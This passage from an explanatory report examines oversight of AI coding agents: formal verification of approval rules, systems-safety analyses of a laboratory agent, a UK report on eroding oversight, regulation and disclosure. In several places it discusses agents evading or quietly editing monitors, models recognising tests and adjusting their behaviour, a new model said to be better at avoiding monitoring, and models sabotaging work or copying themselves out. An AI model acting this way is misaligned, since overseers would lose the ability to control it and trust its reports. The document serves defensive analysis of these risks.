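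Cedar can also translate two versions of the rules into logic, so that another program can search for a request that one version allows and the other denies. This search would help the company's approvers more than the agent's summary does, because it could show them a specific action that the edit newly permits.

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The project started from existing tests that feed random data into a library to see whether it crashes. The proofs establish that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits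 without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

Those proofs apply to compiled programs, so they don't depend on trusting the compiler. They assume a particular type of processor, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves, and they don't rule out other kinds of bug. A similar proof for the company's verifying program would show that a malformed request can't crash it, but not that it counts to three correctly.

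Verifying that a system counts approvals correctly requires someone to state what correct counting means. Wayne, who teaches formal methods, points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that nobody can verify a property without first having one. Tolmach and Klaus argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the company's own rule requiring "three valid signatures" illustrates their point. A program that accepts one approver's signature three times satisfies that rule. The specification has to require signatures from three different approvers, all on the current list, who signed the same version.

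One large advantage of proofs is that a company can let an agent it doesn't fully trust write them, because the proof checker should reject a wrong proof no matter who wrote it. People still have to understand the specification, which may be only a page long, and keep both it and the checker where the agent cannot edit them.

Even a perfect program would not have prevented many of the large thefts. Bybit's contract, for example, counted its three signatures correctly. Deloitte Tohmatsu cites 2025 figures from TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. Exploits of flawed code accounted for 52 incidents and 12 percent of losses, while attacks on operations (keys, wallets, staff access and web pages) accounted for 45 incidents and 76 percent. Without Bybit, which made up half of the year's losses, the shares would be about 25 and 52 percent, so attacks on operations would still have cost about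 twice as much as code exploits.

### Three safety methods applied to a coding agent

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long studied accidents in which every part worked. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Oxford and SaferAI researchers (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied three of those engineers' methods to a coding agent inside an AI laboratory. They warned that reviewers may be swayed by an agent's own explanation of its code.

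The researchers had no access to an AI laboratory, so they reconstructed a generic one from laws and from safety frameworks, risk reports and model descriptions, mostly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

**STECA**, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, examines a plan for a system. For each task, it asks who is responsible, what they can do and how they learn the result. The public documents described sandboxes, monitors and code review in some detail but were much vaguer about who was in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found no publicly named owner for four tasks:

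- maintaining the rules on which internal resources a model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it for regulators
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Outsiders also could not find out who writes the rules that the sandboxes and access controls enforce. Reviewers check each code change, but nobody is publicly named as checking the combined effect of a year of small exceptions. The laboratories may well have people who do these jobs, but outsiders can't verify it. The company's assessor can ask who is responsible for each task.

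An analyst using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) maps who can give instructions to whom, then examines how harm could result if an instruction is missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) explain in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

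In one of Carlucci's scenarios, safety staff stop an agent only after it has done the damage. The warning may have waited in a queue, or the staff may have understood it but had to follow a slow procedure. At the company, a halt takes 40 minutes in a drill, during which the agent could read 800 customer records. If the monitor also takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, the agent could read 1,400. The drill should therefore start with the suspicious act instead of the order to stop.

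**FRAM**, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is a way to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident. The same policies shape what developers ask for, what the agent may do, how reviewers judge its work and when the monitor raises an alarm. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, delete alarm rules that have never caught anything, and don't add reviewers when the agent writes more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards. The approvers can lose much of their independence even if the list of approvers stays the same.

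A new model can cause a more sudden loss of protection, because it may behave quite differently from the old one, which the monitor is still tuned to. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the agent's activity the monitor covers, how long people take to act on an alert, how much agent-written code there is per reviewer, and how many exceptions are in force and how old they are. The company's assessor could compare these figures from one visit to the next.

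The study is better as a source of questions than as evidence of how laboratories perform. It relies on documents that describe how people are supposed to work, although FRAM requires observing them at work. Other analysts could have drawn the system differently. The researchers used language models to suggest scenarios and then reviewed them, discarding one in which an agent leaks data through side effects of its work because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic. They didn't rank the hazards by likelihood or confirm that any had occurred.

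### Oversight that depends on today's models

The UK AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities about whether people will remain able to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems. The Institute's report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), combines the interviews with a literature review and original analysis. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

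UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight methods still largely work because today's models reason in readable text, have limited ability to game tests, and represent ideas internally in ways researchers can partly interpret. The Institute identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. One is already visible in leading models, which increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

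The experts disagreed about several questions that affect the company:

- Will models that reason in hidden internal states replace those that reason in text? If so, the company's monitor could no longer read the agent's working notes.
- Is it enough to watch and block a model's actions? Taylor calls this a floor for oversight, useful when a harmful act is obviously incriminating. Deleting the log is such an act, but a subtle edit to the monitor isn't.
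- Do staged opportunities to misbehave show how a model will act in real work? If they don't, passing such a test says little about the agent.
- Does training a model to be honest in one setting make it honest in others?

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers state which properties their safety claims depend on and keep measuring them. They also recommend keeping some monitoring channels out of training. A model trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy it, so developers need another monitor that is unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Monitors that fail for the same reasons pose the same problem as approvers with shared dependencies, and Taylor wants more research into which monitoring methods fail together.

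These are expert judgements, and not every interviewee necessarily supports the recommendations. In a personal comment made before the incidents of July 2026, Taylor rated current oversight "pretty decent" and thought that people could usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things. In September, Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra performed better but was also better at avoiding monitoring. The company's assessor should therefore treat a new version of the agent as a reason to retest the monitor, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

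### What outsiders can require

California, the European Union and Japan have produced rules or guidance relevant to these questions, and AI laboratories have made their own commitments.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of those assessments. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers have 15 days to report a safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and must protect whistleblowers.

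The law doesn't require a quorum or specify who must control the monitor. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, so it often wouldn't cover an agent quietly weakening one company's monitor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Its section on insider threats counts models among the possible insiders, because a model might copy itself out or sabotage work. The measures include background checks, staff training, sandboxes and checks for tampering with training data, but they mainly protect model weights and do not cover who could change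 a monitor.

The most detailed questions come from Japan's work on cryptocurrency. Japan's Financial Services Agency published a cybersecurity policy for exchanges in April 2026, and Deloitte Tohmatsu followed in June with a study for the agency that does not represent its official views. Deloitte Tohmatsu advises exchanges to examine a supplier's access rights, subcontractors, log monitoring and program changes. If the supplier offers an assurance report, the exchange should check its scope, date, exclusions, the evaluators' qualifications and whether the supplier fixed the problems found.

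Those checks would matter to the company's customer because an accurate report on the approval service could leave out the identity provider, which is where the quorum fails. Deloitte Tohmatsu also recommends that exchanges add their own approvals, limits and automatic suspension in case a supplier's controls fail.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say that their security protects against both external and internal adversaries. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic's two risk reports from early 2026 list hardware security keys, separated networks and a requirement that several people approve access to the most sensitive assets. Anthropic says these measures protect against unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones, and a capable coding agent with broad access could well count as sophisticated. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up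 investigations catch misaligned models.

| Source | Who has to follow it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published framework, possibly with redactions; risk summaries and incident reports go to the state |
| EU code | Developers that sign it | Summaries where needed to manage risk; fuller documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| Japan's 2026 study | Nobody, though it may inform supervision of exchanges | The recommendations, but not what each exchange finds at its suppliers |
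| Laboratories' commitments | The laboratory that made them | Whatever the laboratory publishes |

SB 53 and the EU code do not apply to the company if it only uses a model that someone else developed, but it can still write similar requirements into its contracts. For example, it could require the model's developer to report attempts to evade monitoring, and the supplier of its approval service to say who can administer the service.

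### How much to disclose

Attackers can use a description of a company's defences. Before the Binance theft of October 2026, the attackers approached an engineer whose profile on a recruitment site mentioned the exchange. With a published list of approvers, an attacker wouldn't have to search for someone to approach. The AI system being overseen may also read what a company publishes. OpenAI has acknowledged that its coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues note that developers treat the gaps in their monitoring as sensitive and don't disclose them to the models they monitor.

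But secrecy also makes a claim of independence impossible to check. After the KelpDAO theft, outsiders could not test LayerZero's claim that its two nodes were independent until the company published its full report. STECA led to the same difficulty, because outsiders cannot distinguish a responsibility that nobody holds from one whose holder the laboratory hasn't named.

Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works, only on secrets such as keys that people can easily guard and replace. Under this principle of open design, the company can publish its threshold, its waiting period and the rule that authors may not approve their own changes, while withholding names, network addresses and the exact patterns that trigger an alarm. The principle doesn't settle every case, because the agent's ignorance does give the monitor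 some protection.

It would be particularly useful for the customer to know the largest number of approvers that any single account can reach. An attacker learns little if the published number is two of five, but if it is three, as the assessor found, the attacker learns that a single account is enough. The company should therefore fix the problem before it discloses the number. Until then, the customer can reasonably assume that a single account is enough.

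Carlucci and colleagues propose two levels of disclosure. The public would see aggregate or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, would receive the full data in confidence. This is a sensible compromise, but the auditor's files would describe the weaknesses of every company it inspects. The customer would also have to trust the auditor's judgement. If the auditor reviewed the evidence using the same AI model as the company's agent, the two could miss the same problems.

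An internal audit team could reduce the number of outsiders who need those details. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists access controls, logging, monitoring and override controls among the subjects such a team could give assurance on. The team could inspect live settings every week without sending them outside the company. However, its members would work for the same employer as the approvers and would probably log in through the same identity provider.
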